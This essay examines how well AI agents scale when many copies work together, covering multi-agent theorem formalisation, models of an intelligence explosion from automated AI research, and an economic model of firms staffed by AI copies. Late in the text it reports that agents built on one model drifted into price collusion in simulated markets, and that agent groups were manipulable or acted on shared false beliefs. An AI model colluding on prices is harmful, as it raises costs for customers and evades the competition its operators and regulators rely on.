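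Ord's estimates of λ imply that a team twenty times as large should need roughly 2.5 to 4.5 times as many tokens for the same result. This team needed fewer, but it also had a newer model, and Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove, the definitions they use and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Settling on definitions and milestones is a large part of formalising a theorem, so the two teams didn't do the same job, and nobody can calculate λ by comparing them.

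The token counts suggest that many of the thousand agents were often idle. The second team had at least ten times as many agents as the first but wrote only about three times as many tokens an hour (about 70 million, compared with 23 million), so its average agent wrote less than a third as much. Some agents were probably waiting for Lean to check their work, and others may have had nothing useful to do. Hardware was also a limit. When agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, so Anthropic gave each of the thousand its own virtual machine.

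In Tsinghua University's FormaTheoria project, running independent tasks in parallel was 4.2 times as fast as running them one after another, according to 韩 (2026), *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper. The project's largest network had 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependencies had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long and the agents had to work upwards from the bottom, they could still work on an average of 66 statements at once. The structure of the mathematics therefore doesn't explain why the gain stopped at 4.2. One likely reason is that, to keep the project consistent, FormaTheoria makes changes one at a time whenever they could affect the whole project. By Amdahl's law, a 4.2-fold gain means that at most 24% of the work was serial.

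### When the published proof is wrong

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents that turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean, according to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). They gave the agents a blueprint of the proof to start from. The work was split into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

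Axiom's agents had more human help than Anthropic's. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors. If all of them had worked on it every day for the 24 days, that would equal one person working every day for about two years, not counting preparation.

The classification's final statement is also harder for people to check than Fermat's. Anyone can read Fermat's equation and confirm that the computer proved the right theorem. The classification mentions sixteen infinite families of one type and 26 exceptional groups, and a mistake in defining any of them could mean that the computer has correctly proved a different theorem.

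Formalisation exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. The most serious was a false step in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Repairing it took a new theorem and the help of two specialists, Lyons and Solomon. Until then, the agents had been translating an existing argument. When a step fails, every result that depends on it is in doubt until somebody finds another route, and the other agents may have very little to do on that branch in the meantime.

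### Searching for a new proof

TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* points out that formalising a known proof is easier than finding a new one. OpenAI's 10,000-agent run on the Navier–Stokes problem was a search for a new proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down in a finite time, answering a question that had been open for about 90 years.

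The search took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one agent about a century of continuous work. Formal verification took only another 17 hours, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026).

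noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* describes the 10,000 agents as working in separate groups whose members communicated only with one another. OpenAI had also included some questions it considered easier. About 100 agents solved one of these, a problem about the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, in 50 hours. OpenAI then moved computing power to Navier–Stokes and gave the agents working on it the Euler solution as a starting point. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and write new instructions from them. The group that finished the proof worked from such instructions.

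The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the 880,000 total, so much of the benefit of a huge team came from making many separate attempts and passing on the best result. The other 99% wasn't necessarily wasted, because nobody knew beforehand which group would find something useful. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) mentions a debate about how far outside mathematicians, including Tristan Buckmaster, had guided OpenAI to its starting point.

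In a search like this, lemmas can't be assigned to agents in advance, because finding the right ones is most of the problem. Lean can confirm a finished proof, and Anthropic finds that Claude also uses partial formal proofs to test its ideas. But agents can't use Lean to determine which of two unfinished approaches will eventually work. Easy verification lets a laboratory run thousands of attempts without being overwhelmed by wrong answers, though it doesn't make the attempts build on one another.

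### Training agents to work together

Developers could try to train that skill directly, but it has proved difficult. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI researchers, agents they train in teams readily settle into working independently.

Suppose, for illustration, that agents solve 40% of their training problems when they work separately and would solve 70% if they divided the work skilfully. At first they divide it clumsily, misunderstand one another and solve only 30%. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored best, so it favours working separately, and the agents stop dividing the work long before they could become good at it.

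Another obstacle is working out which agent's actions led to a success, which Virani calls credit assignment and lists as an open problem. If a thousand agents prove a theorem and training rewards them all equally, it also rewards those that repeated another agent's work or did nothing. Rewarding only the agent that completed the last step would be worse, since it would teach agents to wait until a proof is nearly finished. A developer could rerun the task without one agent to see what difference that agent made, but doing this for each of a thousand agents would take a thousand more runs.

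Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat another agent as a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer. They struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. Mathematics may have gone so well because a formal lemma is about as clear a request as one agent can make of another.

Epoch AI nevertheless argued in August 2025 that laboratories would train models to coordinate. It reasoned that many tasks are valuable enough to justify the extra tokens and that most economically important work can be split up, though it called the exact share an open question. At the time, developers wrote each agent's role into its instructions by hand and sometimes fixed the number of agents. Epoch AI expected better training to make this unnecessary, as it had with "let's think step by step",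 a phrase users once added to their questions. With enough computing power and trial and error, models would learn when to start more agents, how to split a task and how to handle conflicts.

The second Fermat proof partly supports this. In the summer the agents needed a specialised platform and a researcher, but by November they needed only a database and a short set of instructions. Anthropic still chose to use 1,000 agents and one leader, though, and its software sent the leader 19 reminders to keep going. The improvement may also have come from a model that was better at mathematics, with no special training in teamwork. Anthropic could test this by giving the same 60 statements to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents running the same model.

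## An AI laboratory staffed by copies

Agents can check a mathematical proof by running it through Lean, but to test a new way of training a language model, they have to train one with it and measure the result, which takes processors and time. Even so, debates about copied workers most often focus on AI research, because its product is better AI. If copies replace a laboratory's researchers and then find ways to run more copies on the same processors, the workforce grows without any hiring and can look for further improvements.

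### Forethought's model

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, examined what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the number of processors stayed fixed. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated that the processors used to train such a model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second, and that the number of copies would reach many millions within a few years.

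A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose training lasts 90 days and covers 15 trillion tokens, and each token takes three times as much computing in training as in use. The same processors could handle 45 trillion tokens in 90 days of use, or 5.8 million a second. A copy working at ten words a second uses about 13 tokens a second, so the processors could run roughly 445,000 copies.

A copy may get much less done than a human researcher, though. Forethought concedes that the first AI able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

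In Forethought's simplest model, research consists of writing papers that reduce the computing power each copy of the AI needs. One copy writes one paper a month. After two papers, the laboratory can run two copies on the same processors. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two copies write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four copies write the next 4.5 in just over a month. The doublings keep getting faster, and after eight months the number of copies in the model becomes infinite. In reality, some physical limit would stop the growth first. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

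Progress holds a steady pace if each doubling of software takes exactly twice as much research as the one before. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the two examples, r is 1.7 and 0.63.

Both examples assume that two copies write twice as many papers as one, so λ is 1. The next table shows the accelerating example with two lower values of λ. In that example, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last.

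| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when the number of copies doubles | × 2 | × 1.74 | × 1.41 |
| First doubling of software | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Second doubling | 1.5 months | 1.7 months | 2.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 5 days | 16 days | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 7.5 months | 11 months | 26 months |

At λ = 0.8 the explosion still happens, but a few months later. At λ = 0.5 each doubling of software efficiency takes 6% longer than the one before, so there is no explosion, but software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient in a little over two years.

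An explosion can still happen with a λ of 0.5. The table changes only λ and keeps the difficulty of finding new ideas the same, but Forethought estimates r from the history of human research, which already includes whatever people lost by working in parallel. In the equation for the growth of ideas, r is λ divided by β, so the outcome depends on whether copies lose more than people did. For image-recognition software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4 for r. If λ was 0.8 for the people behind that figure and is 0.5 for copies, r falls to 0.88 and progress slows. If λ was 0.5 for people and is 0.8 for copies, r rises to 2.2.

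The estimate of 1.4 has a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve problems in formal logic. Forethought first chose a range of 1 to 4 for AI research, partly because these figures leave out new abilities. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because the historical improvements came while researchers were getting ever more computing power, and in this scenario they would not. The new range spans 1, so the model can't be used to determine whether an explosion would happen. Even at r = 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year if the first doubling took a month.

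Forethought is also fairly cautious about the copies' initial effect. It guesses that they might cut the time AI software takes to double its efficiency from about six months to one or two, a speed-up of three to six times. If the workforce had grown a thousandfold, a λ of 0.5 would give a speed-up of 32 times and a λ of 0.8 a speed-up of 250 times. A guess as low as Forethought's makes sense only if something other than the number of researchers would limit the laboratory's progress.

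### Copies of Ava

Commentators on this kind of model disagree about a thought experiment in which a leading laboratory can either duplicate Ava, one of its best researchers, or hire more people.

Those who favour duplication point out that it avoids quality dilution, because the hundredth Ava is as good as the first. The copies start with the same ideas and education, but each can learn a new field or think of something new, so a hundred of them should do nearly a hundred times as much as one.

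Their critics accept this for the first few copies, but argue that in a company made up entirely of Avas, nobody would notice what Ava overlooks. They also argue that science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement between people who think differently, and that asking a chatbot for research ideas five times doesn't produce ideas that are five times as good. Defenders reply that a laboratory would give the copies different tasks instead of asking them all the same thing.

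Which side is right probably depends on the kind of work. A laboratory has thousands of experiments to program, run and debug, and a thousand Avas could take one each. It makes far fewer decisions about which broad approach to pursue, and a thousandth Ava would add little to them because she would probably agree with the first.

Experiments also correct some shared mistakes that a vote among copies could not. If every Ava expects a method to work and it fails, they all find out. A shared blind spot is harder to correct, because no Ava will propose the experiment that would expose it.

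Trammell thinks this lack of variety severely limits today's copies but should be temporary. Developers can change an artificial network far more easily than anyone can change a brain, so with enough investment in further training, a team of AI researchers could eventually think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size. He also expects copies to have an advantage unrelated to ability, since they won't leave to found a competitor. But a laboratory that trains its Avas to be different is no longer just copying a worker, and it has to pay for the variety.

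### Thirty copies of every employee

Both sides of the Ava dispute treat research as something that researchers produce. In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies what else research requires. They asked the researchers to imagine that their company had 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The company would have enough extra computing power to run the copies, and its computing power for research would keep growing at the usual rate.

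According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the five researchers guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. If we treat faster thinking as equivalent to more copies, these guesses correspond to exponents of only 0.10 and 0.44. Most of the researchers thought the main limit would be how long experiments take to run. One said experiments at the company were already waiting for computing power, so more people to design them would not help enormously.

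Computing power is thus a complementary input to AI research, but the researchers thought that copies could get more out of it. Copies could remove bugs before an experiment began, watch it constantly and stop it once the answer was clear. They could also read everything published. The five researchers disagreed about how much the laboratory would gain by choosing its experiments better. One thought that people already choose well and that random variation in the results limits how well anyone could choose. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so picking more of them could help a lot.

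Small experiments would benefit most, because programming them often takes longer than running them. But small experiments can be misleading. One researcher's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that experimented only on small models could have rejected it.

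Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. They were also guessing about a situation nobody had seen. Still, an economic formula helps to show what their guesses imply. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies the formula to AI research. If L is the amount of labour, K the amount of computing power and both start at 1, research output is

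$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here ρ measures how well one input can replace the other, not the correlation between forecasters' errors. If ρ is negative and K stays fixed, output cannot exceed a certain limit, however much labour is added. The table shows four values, with K held at 1.

| ρ | Output with 900 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
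|---|---|---|
| −1 | × 2.0 | × 2 |
| −0.5 | × 3.7 | × 4 |
| −0.2 | × 10 | × 32 |
| −0.07 | × 20 | × 20,000 |

The researchers' guesses of 2 and 20 match the top and bottom rows, and they have very different implications for a laboratory with a billion copies. In the top row, the first 900-fold increase exhausts the gains, while in the bottom row most of the gains come after it. Nobody has good data on ρ. It need not even be negative, since a copy that thinks carefully enough about an experiment may sometimes avoid running it.

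Effective K may not stay fixed either, even if the number of processors does. If better software halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same processors can run twice as many experiments of that kind. Forethought also notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, so a small experiment can sometimes replace a large one.

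Training is another obstacle, because a new generation of AI may need months of training before it can start work. More copies can't shorten that wait directly. But if they made training 30 times as efficient, Forethought suggests, the laboratory could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Forethought expects the need for training to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

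### The slow corporation

People find it hard to imagine a laboratory with far more and far faster researchers than any that exists. So *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) starts from a laboratory with fewer and slower researchers, and compares three imaginary companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
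| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | median at a leading AI company | usual mix at a company that hired quickly | the world's 100 best |
| Total computing power | same | same | same |

The 50 years represent one year of work by copies that think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp has only a week, but it has enough processors to make its total computing power the same.

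Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If computing power were all that limited research, the two companies should achieve about the same in total, which they find implausible. They argue that if losing that much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. Their best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speed-up of about 20 times.

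The argument doesn't depend on a high λ, because the copies' speed contributes far more than their number. It treats the fivefold difference in staff between SlowCorp and NormalCorp as having about the same effect as the fiftyfold difference between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, which amounts to assuming an exponent of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second. Each step then multiplies effective staff by only about three.

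The argument's weak point is its assumption that losses and gains are symmetrical. In the formula for labour and computing power, with ρ at −0.2, a laboratory that lost 99% of its labour would become 17 times slower, while one whose labour grew a hundredfold would become only 6 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much.

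They reply that this happens only if the farm, or the laboratory, starts with its inputs in balance. The computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years to 2025 and remained useful, so the right balance does not seem to be confined to a narrow range. They also imagine aliens whose researchers are 50 times slower than ours. A human laboratory would seem as fantastic to the aliens as an automated one does to us, and the aliens might think, just as wrongly, that their own research was already as fast as their computing power allowed.

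A commenter on the post objects that total computing power is the wrong measure. If the number of experiments close in size to the largest current model matters more, growth has been much slower, because the models have grown too. This is a good objection because it fits the interviewees' point that some methods work only at large scale. AutomatedCorp could respond by developing smaller models and running many more experiments on them. These models would be less capable at first, and AutomatedCorp would have to make up the difference through faster research. One estimate in the discussion puts the initial loss at perhaps about four years of progress in algorithms.

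### Tokens and experiments at OpenAI

Laboratories now use enough agents to provide some evidence. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the growth in that use at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000 each. OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025.

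The 124-fold rise in tokens per researcher exaggerates how much labour OpenAI added, because most of its researchers had used agents only modestly at the start of the year. Naam's comparison of that rise with a 1.6-fold rise in experiments therefore makes the return look too low. By mid-August the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked. If an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a researcher's, people and agents together supplied about four times as much labour as the people alone. The 1.6-fold rise in experiments then implies an exponent of about a third, instead of the 0.1 implied by tokens. If an agent's hour is worth a third of a researcher's, labour only doubled and the exponent is about two-thirds.

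These figures are rough. The counts of tokens, hours and experiments may not cover exactly the same months, and OpenAI's computing power also grew, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The figures are still enough to show that the ratio of tokens to experiments is a poor measure of λ.

A security restriction at OpenAI happened to provide better evidence that computing power is scarce. In August the company found signs that its new Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and restricted research on it. Over the next week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. If processors had been plentiful and ideas scarce, more of the processors would have stood idle.

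OpenAI's laboratory is still a long way from one staffed by copies. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and only a tiny share of the agents' output concerned high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Amdahl's law applies here too, and the serial fraction is the tasks that only people can do.

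### Is research speeding up?

Counts of experiments don't show whether AI itself is improving faster, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, even though AI wrote most of its production code. An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

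Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, sees no sign of runaway acceleration either. He calculates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If his measure is comparable to Forethought's r, then r is now 0.1 to 0.2, well below the bottom of Forethought's range.

The best evidence on the other side appeared two months later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used OpenAI's published data on its base models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025, although the usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also estimated in November that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's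 research, and brought its forecasts forward mainly for that reason.

If the copies caused the sevenfold acceleration, it is hard to argue that they add almost nothing, but more processors or one unusually good human idea could also have contributed. The acceleration is easier to reconcile with the count of experiments, because agents may have improved the quality of experiments more than the number, as some of Forethought's interviewees predicted. Google DeepMind's steady index could also be accurate, since the two companies measured different things and may not use agents equally well.

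### Trammell's missing ceiling

These arguments leave open what happens when there are far more copies than today. Trammell thinks the power of N in the standard models can't be right when N is very large. He imagines a robot factory that hires any number of today's engineers, equipped with today's tools. It still won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement, usually over several rounds.

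No laboratory could have enough processors to try every possible model at once and keep the best one. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to use one result to decide what to try next, so some steps must wait for others.

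Trammell therefore adds to the usual model a second quantity, which he calls parallelisation technology. It covers whatever helps researchers divide their work, do it side by side and combine the results, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once. It also includes software for coordinating teams of agents, and Cursor's reorganised team shows how much such software can improve in six months. At any time, these tools set the parallelisation ceiling. He thinks they have usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to matter more than the ceiling. A laboratory that suddenly had millions of copies could be the first to run into the ceiling.

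The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Forethought's accelerating example, with λ = 1, can illustrate Trammell's three cases. In this example, each doubling of software takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last and lets the laboratory run twice as many copies. Once the laboratory is at the ceiling, though, it can use only as many more copies as its tools allow.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
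|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 75% | the same explosion as without a ceiling |
| 75% | 86% | a slower explosion |
| 50% | 100% | fast but steady growth, with no explosion |

If the ceiling rose by less than 50%, progress would slow. We can't tell from the historical estimates of r which row applies, because human researchers were seldom numerous enough to reach the ceiling. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but he objects to forecasting whether and when it will come without accounting for this number.

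He concedes that copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, and all of them can share code and records of experiments. Replacing people with copies could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Raising it further is a research problem like any other, and adding copies to work on it has the same limits.

His proposed experiment would test larger and larger groups of agents to find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. It could use a small language model called NanoGPT. The experimenters would then improve the agents' coordination tools and measure how far that point moved. The second measurement matters more for an intelligence explosion, because it concerns how fast the limit on useful group size rises. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*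 also concludes that targeted experiments are the best way forward, since the existing data are weak and the models may have the wrong form. One reader of that essay would rather study what stops AI from doing the real work of a laboratory, such as its need for huge amounts of data and its difficulty in learning on the job.

NanoGPT also takes little compute to train, so the agents would rarely have to wait for processors. A laboratory that wants to know how many copies it could use on its largest models would have to repeat the test with fewer processors per agent or with experiments that take days instead of minutes.

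## A firm staffed by copies

A laboratory that already has more copies than it can use gains little from more. But in an economy, when one firm becomes too big to run well, somebody can start another. Copying could therefore change how big firms get and what they pay human experts. Imas and colleagues study both questions by modelling an economy where people and AI copies work for competing firms.

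Economists have long asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because finding and bargaining with outsiders for every task is expensive, so a firm grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it. Oliver Williamson explained in 1967 that the internal costs rise because orders and reports lose detail at each layer of management, and the people at the top gradually lose control. Luis Garicano showed in 2000 that a hierarchy can still save attention if workers pass up only the problems they can't solve themselves.

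### A formula for the best size

The model puts these forces into one formula. In a firm of m workers, each worker produces

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{\phi m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y} \times \frac{1}{1+m}$$

L is the workers' skill. The exponential is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The constant φ, set at 1.75, determines how large that gain can be. The exponent y is coordination ability, or how much workers gain from building on one another's output. The last fraction is the loss from spreading each worker's attention over more colleagues.

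To find the size at which output per worker peaks, we take the logarithm and set its slope to zero. That gives φ/(1+m)² = (1−y)/(1+m), so the best size is

$$m^* = \frac{\phi}{1-y} - 1$$

| Coordination ability (y) | Best size | Output per worker at that size, if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | about 17 | 3.9 |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |

Skill has no effect on the best firm size because L multiplies output by the same factor at every size. If every worker becomes twice as skilled, firms of every size produce twice as much, so six is still the best number of workers.

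At y = 1, output per worker approaches 5.75 as the firm grows but never reaches it. When y is above 1, output per worker rises without limit, so a larger firm can always undercut a smaller one. The rise may be slow, though. At y = 1.05, each worker produces 11.5 units in a firm of a million workers and 16.2 in a firm of a billion.

Firms in the model stop growing long before extra workers stop adding output. Six workers with a skill of 1.8 and a coordination ability of 0.75 produce 29.8 units. Twelve produce 57.2 units in one firm, but 59.5 in two firms of six. The economy can therefore avoid diminishing returns by adding firms. A million copies in firms of the best size would each produce as much as the first few did, if customers bought all the output and no job needed a bigger firm. The formula leaves out jobs like OS/360, which needed a thousand people to work on one product.

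In a very large firm, total output grows in proportion to m^y, so y plays the same role as the duplication exponent λ. Imas and colleagues use Ord's experiments to estimate that the exponent for today's agents is between 0.48 and 0.68. If φ is 1.75, the best firm would then have only two to four agents. Imas and colleagues accept that their range probably understates the value of teams, because it leaves out the time teams save.

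### Fourteen people and cheap copies

The paper's example economy has fourteen people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 at both, but their coordination ability is 0.97, compared with 0.75 for the others. A firm's skill is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores at the two tasks, which penalises a weakness in either. A firm of one coder has a skill of 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has a skill of 5.

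Before AI arrives, the fourteen people form two firms, each with three coders, three writers and one coordinator. Pay is measured in multiples of the cost of running one copy of an AI, and a person who leaves these firms gets 0.25 elsewhere. The coders and writers earn 4.15 each. The coordinators would earn only 0.70 working alone, but they earn 2.41 in the firms because they make everyone else more productive.

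Firms can then run any number of copies of an average AI. Its skill is 1.69 and its coordination ability is 0.78, the averages for the fourteen people assessed one at a time. In firms of seven, the copies produce 4.95 units each, so a unit costs about 0.20 to make. Competition pushes the price down from 0.30 to 0.20, and pay falls to 2.90 for the specialists and 1.30 for the coordinators. Everyone still has a job because a mixed team of people remains much more productive than a team of average copies.

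The specialists' pay falls by 30%, but the price of what they make falls by a third. They can buy about 4% more of that product than before, while the coordinators can buy 20% less. Whether the specialists are worse off depends on how much they spend on things that copies have made cheaper.

The table compares this economy with three others in which the AI is more skilled, coordinates better, or both. The firm sizes are for a market large enough to absorb any amount of output.

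| AI available | Skill | Coordination ability | Best size of an all-AI firm | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Average | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| More skilled | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Better at coordinating | 1.69 | 1.60 | no limit | 0.41 | 0.25, half without work |
| Both | 12 | 1.05 | no limit | 0.27 | 0.25, all without work |

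With the more skilled AI, coordinators earn more than specialists because they help very productive copies work together. When the AI coordinates well itself, firms have little use for human coordinators. Specialists keep their jobs in all four economies with AI, but only because they will work for as little as a quarter of what a copy costs.

A mixed team of people can also beat copies that are each more able than any member of the team. Suppose the AI scores 4 at both tasks. One copy then has a skill of 4, more than twice a coder's 1.8. Adding copies doesn't raise the firm's skill above 4, because they all have the same strengths, whereas a team of coders and writers has a skill of 5. The paper calls this advantage "mosaic intelligence", and it resembles the gain from combining the forecasts of people who make different mistakes.

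People have this advantage partly because the paper includes only one kind of AI. If a developer trained one model with the coders' abilities and another with the writers', a firm could mix copies of the two. No firm would then pay a coder or a writer more than 1, because a copy would do the same work for that price.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

To study how people lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise the pay available elsewhere to 1, the same as the cost of a copy. In one example, the AI's coordination ability stays at 0.96 while its skill rises from 3 to 3.4. Firms that employ only people have already disappeared, and the remaining specialists work alongside copies in a mixed firm. That firm cuts its specialists from about 4.6 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to none by the time the AI's skill reaches 3.3.

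In the other example, skill stays at 4 and coordination ability rises from 0.80. People in balanced teams of six produce 13.8 units each. Copies in firms of their best size produce 12.2 each at first, so all twelve specialists have work. At a coordination ability of about 0.85, copies produce as much as people do. Teams of people then cost more than teams of copies for the same output, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero.

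Tests of individual ability would not predict this drop, because the AI's scores on both tasks never change. But the specialists all leave at once partly because they are equally productive and none will work for less than 1. Real workers differ in both respects, so they would probably lose their jobs at different times.

These results follow from the paper's assumptions and are not forecasts, as its authors stress. They admit that the output formula is a little "ad hoc", and they chose the abilities of the fourteen people to illustrate the argument. They think regulation, competition among AI providers, capacity limits and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over a market.

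The model assumes that a copy costs the same however many are running, but a firm that staffed a whole industry with copies would probably bid up the rent for processors. The model also assumes that firms compete on price. According to 虎嗅网, agents built on the same AI model drifted into price collusion in simulated markets that Anthropic studied, using only public signals. If that happened in real markets, copies could lower costs without lowering prices, and the firms' owners would keep the difference.

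Some early evidence fits the case of an AI that has plenty of skill but coordinates poorly. Studies that Imas and colleagues cite find that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar ones and have flatter hierarchies. Junior employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 7.7 to 19%, while senior jobs and pay have held steady or risen. The paper's explanation is that AI can most easily match junior workers' abilities, while senior workers are still better at coordinating. But firms might make the same cuts because AI does more of the tasks they used to give to juniors, so these figures can't confirm the model's account of firm size.

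### The same mind in every job

Firms of copies will become large only if the copies coordinate well. There are reasons to expect this, because copies of one model are identical, can in principle hand over everything they are working on, and can all pursue the same goal. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) imagines an extreme case, a future Google in which copies of an AI version of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. The copies review every change to the code and conduct every negotiation, and a central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what they learn.

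Patel expects such a firm to avoid the principal–agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests at the company's expense. Copies would exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting them into words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". By Coase's reasoning, firms this easy to coordinate should grow much larger. They could also copy whole teams that worked well together, which no human company can do. The essay is about AI that can do nearly anything a person can, and Patel is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

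Even perfect messages take effort to read. If a thousand agents each read everything the others write, each reads 999 pages for every page it writes. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, reading those 999 pages would cost about five times as much as writing the one, even with the discount for text already stored. Exchanging internal representations could make each message richer, but the recipient would still have to process it. A firm of copies would therefore need a way to decide who reads what, which is the problem Garicano's hierarchies solve. Patel suggests in a footnote that copies may be better off with a limited channel anyway, because compressing a thought forces the sender to find what matters.

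In a test from Anthropic's study, described by 虎嗅网, groups of agents that each held part of the information about a decision chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that held all of it. Making the agents more sceptical led them to dismiss correct objections, and making them more open made them easier to manipulate. Imas and colleagues note that large groups of agents have also acted together on shared false beliefs.

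### Copies that work for different people

Copies of one model don't automatically share a goal, because their goals depend partly on their instructions. In *Worse Together*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when each copy works for a different person. They gave five models 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. In some runs one agent acted for everyone, while in others each user had a separate agent and the agents could usually message one another.

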